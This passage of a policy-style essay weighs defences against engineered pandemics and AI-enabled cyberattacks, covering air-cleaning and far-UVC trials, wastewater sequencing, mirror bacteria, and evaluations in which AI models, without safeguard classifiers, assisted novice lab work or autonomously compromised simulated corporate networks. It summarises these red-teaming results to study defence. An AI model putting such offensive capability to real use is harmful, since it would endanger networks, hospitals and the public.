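Staff reported that the filters typically ran on 97% of days, so neglect probably doesn't explain the result. Each bedroom unit ran on its quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic meters an hour. In a bedroom of 36 cubic meters, that is 1.7 air changes an hour, which would not quite halve the concentration by the formula above. A filter also does little for a resident who is alone in the room, and it can't stop an infection that spreads by touch or between people whose faces are a few inches apart. Hay and colleagues consider weak airflow and close contact possible explanations, but they doubt that residents would have accepted more noise and colder air.

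Much stronger airflow may work better. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study from a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, where ventilation with 14 to 15 air changes per hour led to 97% fewer infections among close contacts. In eight hospitals, opening windows and doors produced a median of 28 air changes per hour. But tuberculosis spreads mainly through the air, so the result may not apply to diseases that also spread by touch.

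Ultraviolet light can inactivate microbes without moving air. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers point them at the upper part of the room. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports that in a randomized trial in Australian care homes, sections with the lamps on had 3.81 respiratory infections in six weeks and sections with them off had 4.17, a difference that could easily be chance. An additional analysis of the whole study period found 0.32 fewer infections per week. In *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) emphasize the total over the whole period, which they call a significant reduction. The six-week comparison deserves more weight because the researchers added the other analysis afterward.

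Far-UVC is shorter-wavelength ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for skin and eyes within legal limits, so it can shine on a whole room while people are in it. Experiments with airborne bacteria found it equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes per hour. If b is 2, this would reduce the concentration by a factor of about 19 to 93, far more than the portable filters could.

There is much less evidence that far-UVC prevents infections. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents for six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, one had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. Infections needing hospital treatment were 88% lower in the first home but only 31% lower in the second, which had more lamps. The 31% reduction could be due to chance. The infection counts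 included urinary tract infections, which mostly don't spread through the air.

Each treated group had only one home, and the homes weren't randomized, so any other difference between them could explain these numbers. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. Two stronger trials use dummy devices so that residents and staff can't tell who is receiving ultraviolet light. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, sets out the plan for the other trial, which tests far-UVC. Neither trial appears to have published results yet.

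A building can be protected from a pathogen in the outside air by filtering the air it takes in. A high-efficiency filter stops at least 99.97% of particles, so if all the air comes in through one, the concentration of particles from outside is about 3,300 times lower indoors. If 1% of the air gets in without passing through the filter, this protection factor drops to 97. A fan that blows in enough filtered air can prevent such leaks, because air then flows outward through the cracks. Snyder-Beattie's target is for a random group of people to be able to retrofit a building within two weeks, using materials at hand or in storage, and reach a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. Household insulation might serve as the filter and a furnace fan as the blower. He budgets $5–10 million a year to develop the instructions, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary people can carry out such a retrofit.

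He is also interested in triethylene glycol, a vapor that seems to kill airborne microbes and be safe to breathe. The United States already makes enough of it to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously. Lerner and colleagues see strong emerging evidence for both triethylene glycol and far-UVC, but consider the long-term safety and effectiveness of both unsettled. Far-UVC can also produce ozone and fine particles. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a small conference room.

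Lerner and colleagues point out that a defense that runs every day has to cost less to run, do less harm over years of exposure, and keep working when people forget about it, compared with one that people switch on in an emergency. A defense that is always running also helps a defender facing extortion. Suppose a release would force the world into masks and lockdown for a month and cut output by 10%. That would cost about $1 trillion even if nobody died, and the forty could demand a share of it for not releasing their pathogen. If the air in every building were already clean enough to stop an outbreak, their threat would be much weaker.

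### Detecting a new pathogen in time

For the third pillar, Snyder-Beattie wants the world to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. He calculates that if infections double every three days, this means noticing the pathogen when about 0.1% of people have had it. Ten doublings multiply infections by 1,024, so everybody would be infected 30 days later. Half the world would be infected after nine doublings, or 27 days, slightly less than the month he wants. Real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, so the model probably overstates the speed of the last few doublings.

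But 0.1% of the world is eight million people, so if the pathogen kills most of those it infects, millions would die even with a detection system that meets this target. Detection can therefore help save civilization while still leaving the forty with enormous leverage. Detecting the pathogen at 0.01% would cut infections at that point to 800,000 but gain only ten days, which slow laboratories or hesitant officials could easily use up.

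Sewage is convenient to monitor because one sample covers a whole city. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in the sample (metagenomic sequencing) without deciding in advance what to look for. Human viruses are rare in sewage, though. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which viruses of all kinds made up less than 0.6% of the sequenced fragments (reads), even after researchers filtered out bacteria.

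Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined four sets of sewage sequencing data with public health records to estimate what share of reads comes from each of 11 viruses. An early version of their study estimated that when 1% of people catch the virus that causes Covid-19 in a given week, it accounts for between one in ten billion and one in ten million reads, depending on the dataset.

A simple calculation shows how much this range matters. If a laboratory sequences the same number of reads every week, the number it needs is

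R = (n × 1%) / (s × p)

where n is the number of reads it takes to recognize the pathogen, s is the pathogen's share of reads when 1% of people catch it in a week, and p is the share of people who have ever been infected by the time of detection. Suppose n is 100 and p is 0.1%. At the higher share, the laboratory needs ten billion reads a week, and at the lower share it needs ten trillion. Sequencing recently cost just under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, so the weekly bill for each population would be about $10,000 or $10 million.

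*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford et al., 2026) describes CASPER, the US network that produced the largest public collection of such data. CASPER covers 13 million people at 27 sites in nine states. Over two years it produced 1.2 trillion read pairs from 1,206 samples, or between 11 and 12 billion a week. If infections were equally common at all the sites, this would be enough in the favorable case and about a thousandth of what the unfavorable case requires. A real outbreak would start in a few places, and perhaps none of them would be among the 27 sites.

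CASPER's data follow the known trends for Covid-19, influenza and RSV, so the method can track known viruses, but recognizing an unknown one is harder. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, one of the groups behind CASPER, uses the data to find known pathogens and signs of genetic engineering. An attacker could try to avoid leaving such signs.

Sampling travelers can also give early warning, since they can carry a disease around the world within days. *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026) describes work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on sequencing wastewater from airplanes. How well this works may depend more on how much other microbes obscure the viruses than on whom the samples come from.

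*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) uses a model of a deployed military population to compare three ways of deciding when to sequence: waiting for people with symptoms, relying on wearable sensors, and sampling the environment continuously. Continuous sampling was fastest for a disease like the original Covid-19, but its lead shrank when the disease was highly contagious or caused symptoms in most people. It therefore helps most against a disease that spreads with few symptoms, and least against a fast-spreading one with obvious symptoms, which doctors would soon notice anyway. Demarsh and colleagues stress that nobody knows how well the sequencing would perform in practice, and recommend a limited trial deployment.

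### Silent infections, crops and mirror bacteria

HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, and severe symptoms typically appear eight to ten years after infection. An airborne disease with the same delay could reach most of the world before anybody knew it was dangerous. Stockpiled masks would not help during that time because nobody would have a reason to wear them. Continuous sequencing and air cleaning could help, since neither depends on people feeling ill. The long delay would also give a defender years to find a treatment for people already infected.

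Masks and clean rooms don't protect crops. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie personally estimates that attacks on people account for more than 95% of biological risk today, attacks on agriculture for less than 5%, and attacks on the environment for less than 1%. If people became very hard to infect, attacks on agriculture would probably account for a larger share.

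Growing food in greenhouses built like high-security laboratories would be very expensive. Shulman thinks feeding each person would take thousands of square feet, and at $1,000 per square foot, 2,000 square feet would cost $2 million. If a pathogen attacks only people, growers can work outdoors in suits and sterilize the harvest, but this doesn't help if the pathogen kills crops. With large food reserves, famine would take months to arrive, giving a defender time to develop resistant crops.

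Mirror bacteria would be the hardest case. They are hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognize them, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. Nobody has made one, but experts think it could happen within a few decades, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026). The bacteria might infect plants and animals as well as people. Participants in a National Academies workshop (2026) discussed whether mirror bacteria could persist and spread across whole ecosystems.

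If the bacteria lived in soil and dust, there would be no infected person to wear a second mask, so someone outdoors would have to rely on a protection factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough. Some elastomeric respirators regularly exceed 300 or even 1,000, and some military gas masks exceed 10,000. People would also need sealed, filtered buildings to eat and sleep in. David Vetter, a boy with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. Finland and Switzerland have shelters designed to keep out biological weapons for all their citizens, who make up only about 0.2% of the world's population.

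The other two pillars would be weaker as well. Mirror bacteria might not respond to antibiotics, and existing detection tools might miss them, as NTI's *Risky Business* warns. Scientists have suggested releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria, but according to The Debrief, they think fighting mirror bacteria already in the environment could be very difficult.

Kalra and colleagues conclude that prevention has to succeed before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defense may be impossible afterward. They would treat countermeasures only as "constrained contingencies". Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful, but the two positions are largely compatible, since he mainly asks how people could survive, and a filter on every house would not protect forests, wild animals or open fields.

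This makes mirror bacteria a promising weapon for threatening a defender that cares about the living world, provided the attacker is willing to die or has its own shelters. Kalra and colleagues also worry about people who wrongly believe they could control such a weapon. The best defense is to stop anyone from making it, which requires monitoring laboratories, although filters and masks were supposed to make such surveillance unnecessary. Kalra and colleagues recommend openness and cooperation between today's scientific powers, because secrecy could start a race. A dominant defender would have no rival superpower to race against, but it would still have to detect a small laboratory in time.

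### Adherence, distribution and life behind barriers

Snyder-Beattie's plan depends on people wearing their masks properly. He argues that people would be highly motivated to do so if infection meant certain death. That seems plausible for a visible plague, but motivated people can still wear masks that fit badly. Health workers in Peru who treated tuberculosis patients during the Covid-19 pandemic had good reasons to be careful, but *Quantitative Fit Testing on Filtering Facepiece Respirators* shows some of them with visible gaps at the nose and straps so stretched that they had to tie them. Montazeri and Sandbrink (2022), in *Innovating Respirators*, list discomfort, shortages and insufficient protection among the problems with protective equipment in that pandemic.

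A dominant defender could greatly improve how well masks fit. Its robots could measure every face, make a mask to match and replace worn straps, and a better design might be comfortable enough to wear all day. It would have more trouble with people who refused to wear a mask, because it could force them only by taking away their freedom. Cleaning the air in buildings requires less cooperation, which is a strong argument for it even though the trials so far are disappointing.

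Distribution is mainly a problem of labor and preparation. Snyder-Beattie wants most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an alarm. Current stockpiles and factories probably couldn't supply enough, according to ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025). In the United States, the rules for respirators cover workplaces, and the National Academies' *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022) finds that no structure exists for meeting the general public's needs. A defender with abundant robots could put a respirator in every home in advance. It could also have robots run the power stations and deliver food, so hardly anyone would have to go out.

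How widely the defender has to distribute its defenses depends on what it wants to prevent. *Peak defense vs trough defense in biosecurity* discusses whether very strong protection for some people matters more than moderate protection for everyone. Strong protection for a few might be enough to prevent extinction, but everyone else could still be at risk. Even perfect protection for 99% of people would leave 80 million vulnerable.

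The defender would also need to know that its protections worked. With unlimited staff, it could run the English filter trial in 10,000 care homes instead of 91, which would make the estimate about ten times as precise. But the trial would still measure ordinary winter infections, and a pathogen designed to survive ultraviolet light or spread by touch might behave differently. The defender could be more confident in a sealed mask or building, because the protection follows from physics and the main uncertainty is leaks, which robots could check for every day.

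Snyder-Beattie agrees that staying indoors is not viable in the long term. In his plan, barriers keep people alive and industry running until scientists develop medical countermeasures. This works if the countermeasures arrive, and they probably would against many viruses, especially with a superintelligent defender doing the research. But mirror bacteria in the soil might force people to stay behind barriers for much longer.

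Even very good barriers sometimes fail. Shulman cites an accident rate of about one per several hundred worker-years in the safest laboratories. If people lived behind similar barriers and averaged one dangerous exposure per 300 years, about 15% would have one within 50 years. More research and better robots could lower that rate a great deal. Robots could also build large domes with trees and sunlight, though no plausible amount of labor would enclose all outdoor space.

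## Controlled tests of AI-assisted attack and defense

A defender would have less need for domes and filters if small groups could not make dangerous pathogens. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make effective biological weapons, so the threat from such groups depends a good deal on whether AI can supply the missing skill. In software, AI could help either side, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws. Researchers have tested AI assistance in both fields, using a laboratory for biology and simulated networks for software. Because they controlled the conditions, the results are easier to interpret than a real attack, but they also depend on what the researchers gave the attacker and whether anyone was defending.

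### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of AI assistance in biology ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 people could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

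Three of the tasks formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The result is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial ended up with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

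The partial results favor AI a little. In the AI group, 69% grew the cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect is therefore probably positive and probably modest. It also didn't seem to build up from one task to the next, since the estimated multiplier for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, again with a wide interval.

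A modest gain can still matter to a defender that fears a single success. If 100 groups each had a 1% chance of building a weapon, and AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.42, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 63% to 76%.

The trial is much weaker evidence about what trained people could do with 2026 models. The 2025 models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble noticing. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. A trained biologist could also have caught the errors and asked better questions, though they would have needed less help with the basics. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Someone who already has that skill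 lacks only the knowledge, which is what the models are best at providing. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models do far better on written tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that they now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The trial gives good reason to doubt that such scores carry over to novices using the models. If a few of the forty people with the pathogen were experienced virologists, the trial would provide little evidence about them.

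Hong and colleagues also gave every participant an equipped laboratory and a stock of premade DNA fragments. A group working in secret would have to buy or make its DNA, which gives the defender a chance to intervene. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders against known dangerous sequences. A test of such screening has to measure false alarms as well as catches. Suppose one order in a million is dangerous, and the screen flags 99% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each dangerous order it caught. Today's companies might give up on checking them all, but a dominant defender with abundant AI labor could investigate every alarm. It would still have to cover every seller and every machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA, because the group needs only one unscreened source.

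### Attacks on simulated networks

An attack on software requires no lab work, so AI can attempt all of it alone. AISI tests this on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practicing attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model averaged 16.

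In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The difference between 3 and 6 out of 10 could easily be due to chance. A second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version failed to complete it, and the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

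Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The attacker also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access.

The lack of defenders could matter enormously in an attack with so many steps, because even a rather inattentive defender can defeat a long attack. To complete 32 steps 60% of the time, a model has to succeed at each with a probability of about 98.4%, if the steps are independent. If a defender had a 10% chance of noticing each step and threw the attacker out at once, the attacker would get through unnoticed only 3.4% of the time, and its overall success rate would drop from 60% to about 2%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real defenders are slower and a skilled attacker would take steps that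 are hard to notice.

AISI has since built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. Specialists reviewed the design for security, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, but two did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

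The models had only a goal: to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A misconfigured router made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking through the outer ones. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Zero Energy had automated software guarding individual machines, which partly answers the objection that AISI's earlier networks were undefended. But the network had no human or AI security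 team to respond to the attack.

Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He notes that many real companies may be less secure than the simulated one. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British corporate networks on their own.

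Other tests give some support to his caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion the two models were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. Evasion is presumably the skill an intruder needs most on a monitored network. The newer model's success on Zero Energy may therefore owe little to better evasion, and the gap between the two models might have been much smaller if the network had been monitored.

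Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI also uses the word in its definition of a critical cyber capability, which a model has if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra in this category. Whether a dominant defender's systems would resist such a model depends on which specific protections they have.

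The cost-exchange ratio looks terrible for the defender if we compare only the $168 price of an attack with the five months it took to build the network. The defender could also have run the same attacks first. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 and shown which routes the model takes. The defender would then have had to close those routes and rerun the attacks until the model found no new ones. The important unknown is the cost of these repairs, which AISI did not set out to measure.

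In a similar two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading models to look for errors in the setup of a copy of AISI's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This shows that the models can help defenders of real systems, but nobody knows how many errors they missed.

### How many flaws can AI find and repair?

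Testers can measure how many flaws a search misses by planting the flaws themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. *SoK* (2026), a detailed analysis of the contest, ranks it as the largest yet for AI systems that find and repair flaws in real software without human help. For the final, DARPA hid 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average.

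These totals combine the work of all seven systems. A defender using only one of them could not have done better and would probably have done worse. But the technology was improving fast. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15 in what appears to have been the semifinal.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Six is a small sample, but much of the software that runs computers and industrial equipment is written in C, so this weakness might matter more than the overall average suggests.

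A patching rate of 61% is far below the roughly 99% that made attacks unlikely to succeed in the flaw-finding model with ten flaws. The contest predates the models that broke into Zero Energy, so a repeat today might well go better. Even then, a high patching rate on planted flaws might not carry over to real ones, because planted flaws may be of different kinds from those programmers create by accident.

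For real flaws, a defender can estimate the total from two independent searches. Suppose one system finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, of which 30 are also on the first list. The second system has found half of the first system's flaws. If it has also found about half of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together the two systems have found 80, so about 20 remain. A dominant defender could do this with many different systems and get a good idea of its progress. The method fails if all the systems miss the same flaws, because those flaws never enter the calculation and the estimate would be too low.

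### What a proof of correctness guarantees

Formal verification avoids this problem for some kinds of flaw. The defender writes a specification of exactly what the program must do, then proves mathematically that the program always does it, rather than searching for inputs that trigger flaws.

Take a program that copies a visitor's message into a space with room for 64 characters. If it kept writing beyond the end of that space, an attacker could overwrite whatever came next, which is a classic way to seize control of a machine. With 256 possible values for each character, there are about 10^154 different messages of exactly 64 characters, so no tester could try them all. A proof covers every message in a few lines:

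1. The program keeps a counter that starts at 0.
2. Before it writes each character, it checks that the counter is below 64, and stops if it is not.
3. It writes the character at the position given by the counter, then adds 1 to the counter.
4. The counter never goes down, so it is never negative, and every write is at a position from 0 to 63.

The program can never write outside its space, no matter what the message says or how clever the sender is. The defender has covered every case of this particular kind of flaw, so it doesn't need a lead over the attacker. Lohn (2025) argues more generally in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that even superhuman AI attackers would have fewer ways in if AI helped defenders make more of their systems provably secure.

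The proof covers only what the specification mentions. The program above might satisfy the specification and still send a copy of each message to a stranger. It is easy to specify that a program must not overrun its memory, but much harder to specify that a hospital's computers must be safe to use. No proof that a program meets its specification will reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

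The proof also assumes that the processor follows its instructions correctly, that other programs don't alter the memory, and that the compiler doesn't introduce errors. An attacker who can't defeat the proof can try to break one of these assumptions instead. The router in Zero Energy shows how this might happen. A company could prove that its servers accept certain requests only from addresses inside the network. The proof would be valid and the servers would behave as proved, but an outsider who forged an inside address could still get in. A proof about a program also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

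Proving software correct takes a lot of work, and a change to the program can require a new proof. Superior ability would help the defender a great deal, since an AI that could write proofs easily might verify software that today's engineers can only test. People could rely on those proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, because a small program can check each step. They would still have to read the specification and decide whether it correctly describes what the software should do.

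A defender also doesn't need to verify everything. If a power station's controls accept commands only through a small verified program, an attacker can't use flaws in the station's email system to send them commands, provided the controls have no other connection. Verification is therefore best combined with a design that concentrates most of the risk in a few small parts. This approach suits a defender that can rebuild its systems from scratch better than one that has to protect decades of accumulated software.

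### The length of the lead

If no proof rules out a flaw, the defender has to find it before attackers can. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long the defender currently has to do so. *Open-weight models* are AI models whose parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them without the developer's safeguards. AISI tested two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found they performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

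The estimate combines two kinds of test. On short tasks that test one specific skill each, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it got only about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has few simulated networks to run attacks on. When a model stalls partway through a long attack, AISI also can't tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

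The longer the best closed model's lead over open models, the more time the defender has to repair flaws before open models can find them. Suppose the closed model can find 1,000 flaws in the defender's systems, and open models will be able to find the same ones later. The defender repairs a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month.

| Length of the lead | Flaws left if the defender repairs half each month | Flaws left if it repairs a tenth each month |
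|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 63 | about 656 |
| 7 months | about 8 | about 478 |
| 24 months | almost certainly none | about 80 |

A fast defender benefits greatly from a few extra months, while a slow one is still exposed after two years. Delays in installing patches on live networks suggest that many of today's defenders belong in the right-hand column.

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by checking how old the closed model is that an open model matches. After a sudden advance, this can make the frontier seem closer than it is. GLM-5.2 came out after Mythos Preview but matched older and much weaker models, and nobody could know in July how long open models would take to catch up with Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jump. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation found that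 Kimi K3, a later open model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

Help Net Security reports that in December the NCSC cited a gap of 4 to 6 months and expected open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Abilities can change greatly in a few months. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a defender one such step ahead would face attackers who always failed at something its own models could do reliably.

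These figures measure how quickly one company's product catches up with another's when the companies use similar methods and publish much of what they learn. It would be a mistake to extend them to a dominant defender, whose lead might last for decades if it controlled the supply of computer chips, or end overnight if somebody stole a copy of its software. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't help determine which of these is more likely.

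The figures also describe attackers' tools, but the outcome depends on how the defender uses its own. A hospital that never uses the best closed models gains nothing from their lead. The figures cover only cyber skills, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. A gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking therefore doesn't imply a similar gap in biology, where a group also needs materials and practice.

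Even when a defender is far more capable than its attackers, its chance of stopping an attack is unknown. In AISI's ranges, each model attacks a fixed network, so the results don't show how the balance changes with the defender's lead. To learn that, researchers would have to test strong defending models against weaker attacking ones and repeat the contest with increasingly wide gaps in ability. If successful attacks became steadily rarer as the gap widened, there would be some reason to expect a dominant defender to stop nearly all of them. If the success rate leveled off at 5%, a greater lead might never remove the attackers' leverage.

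### Eighteen arguments about attack and defense

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer networks. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and considered how better AI might change them. He found no single answer, because AI would strengthen some arguments and weaken others. The controlled tests are relevant to about a third of the arguments he collected.

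| Argument | Side it favors | Evidence from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defense | AISI designed Zero Energy to be secure, but one setup error helped the models get in |
| Attackers must penetrate all defenses | Defense | Models completed all 32 steps of an attack, with no guards to stop them |
| Attack takes time | Defense | GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours, which is little time for a human team to respond |
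| Defenders can observe their networks | Defense | AISI's ranges had no security team; the evasion scores are indirect evidence |
| Attackers only need one success | Offense | A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, if failures have no cost |
| Defense requires reliability | Offense | DARPA rewarded accurate patches, but no customers depended on the patched programs |

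The argument that an attacker needs to succeed only once depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. In a cyber range, a failed run wastes a little computing time. On a guarded network, the defender might notice the attempt and learn from it. Lohn adds that more frequent attacks also give defenders more chances to trace them to their source.

Lohn also lists resilience. Defenders can limit the damage in advance by keeping backups and manual controls, and by not connecting the most dangerous systems. AISI's tests end when the model takes control, so they don't measure how quickly the victim would recover. If a hospital could restore its systems in ten minutes, even an attacker who controlled them completely could extort little from it.

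Lohn points out that defenders can use as much computing power as they can afford on their own premises, while an intruder has to compute on the victim's machines or send data out, and risks detection either way. A defender can, for example, scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws without having to hide the activity. This advantage would grow with the defender's resources, but it doesn't apply to software that attackers can download and study on their own computers.

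Lohn's most useful example for judging a huge lead is a defending AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses while an attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker can still get in if even one of its thousand is not among the million. If both AIs find weaknesses at random from the same pool, the defender must have fixed about 99.995% of the pool to keep the chance of such a gap below 5%, which leaves no more than about 50 unfixed. In Lohn's alternative case, the defender finds everything the attacker finds and more, so the attacker has nothing left to use.

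The second case seems more likely when the two systems are of the same kind and one is better, and the first when attackers use unusual methods or look in odd places. A direct test would give the same code to a strong model and a weak one and count the flaws that only the weak one found. If that number stayed near zero across many programs and many kinds of weak model, a large lead would be worth much more than the random case suggests. If it didn't, the defender might do better to imitate its attackers' methods than to keep improving its own.

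Lohn also lists the attacker's freedom to choose a target, which a test with one target can't measure. A group that wants to shut down one particular hospital has to defeat that hospital's defenses, but a group that would settle for any hospital can try a thousand. If 99% of them were perfectly secure, ten would still be vulnerable, and an AI attacker could find them for perhaps a few hundred dollars per attempt.

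## Ransomware and AI-run intrusions on live networks

Many criminals already extort hospitals without caring which one they hit. Many use *ransomware*, software that encrypts a victim's files, and demand money for the key. Ransomware is the closest thing to an observed market in extortion, because criminals make thousands of demands a year and researchers can estimate how many victims pay, and how much. These figures show how criminals respond when a defense makes one kind of threat less valuable, but we can't use them to predict what a dominant defender would have to concede.

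### How many victims pay

Coveware handles extortion cases for victims. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), 28% of victims in Coveware's cases paid in the first quarter of 2024 and 36% in the second, but only 19% paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record. Veeam owns Coveware and sells backup software, so it benefits when companies restore their files instead of paying. It also says the data come from its own cases and don't represent the whole market.

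Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports a much steeper fall in the share of victims who paid. It estimates that about 79% paid in 2022, 72% in 2023 and 64% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and 28% in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. But the number of attacks that criminals claimed rose by 50% in 2025. If Chainalysis divides payments by claimed attacks, then for every 100 victims in 2024, 64 paid, and for the corresponding 150 victims in 2025, 42 paid. The number of payers would then have fallen by about a third, while the rate fell by more than half.

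FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counts ransomware payments that banks and other financial firms report. The table combines its totals from *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) with the other two series.

| Year | Share who paid (Chainalysis) | Share who paid, second quarter (Coveware) | Total payments (Chainalysis) | Total payments (FinCEN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
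| 2022 | 79% | – | – | about $620 million |
| 2023 | 72% | – | – | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 64% | 36% | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | 28% | 26% | $820 million so far | – |
| 2026 | – | 19% | – | – |

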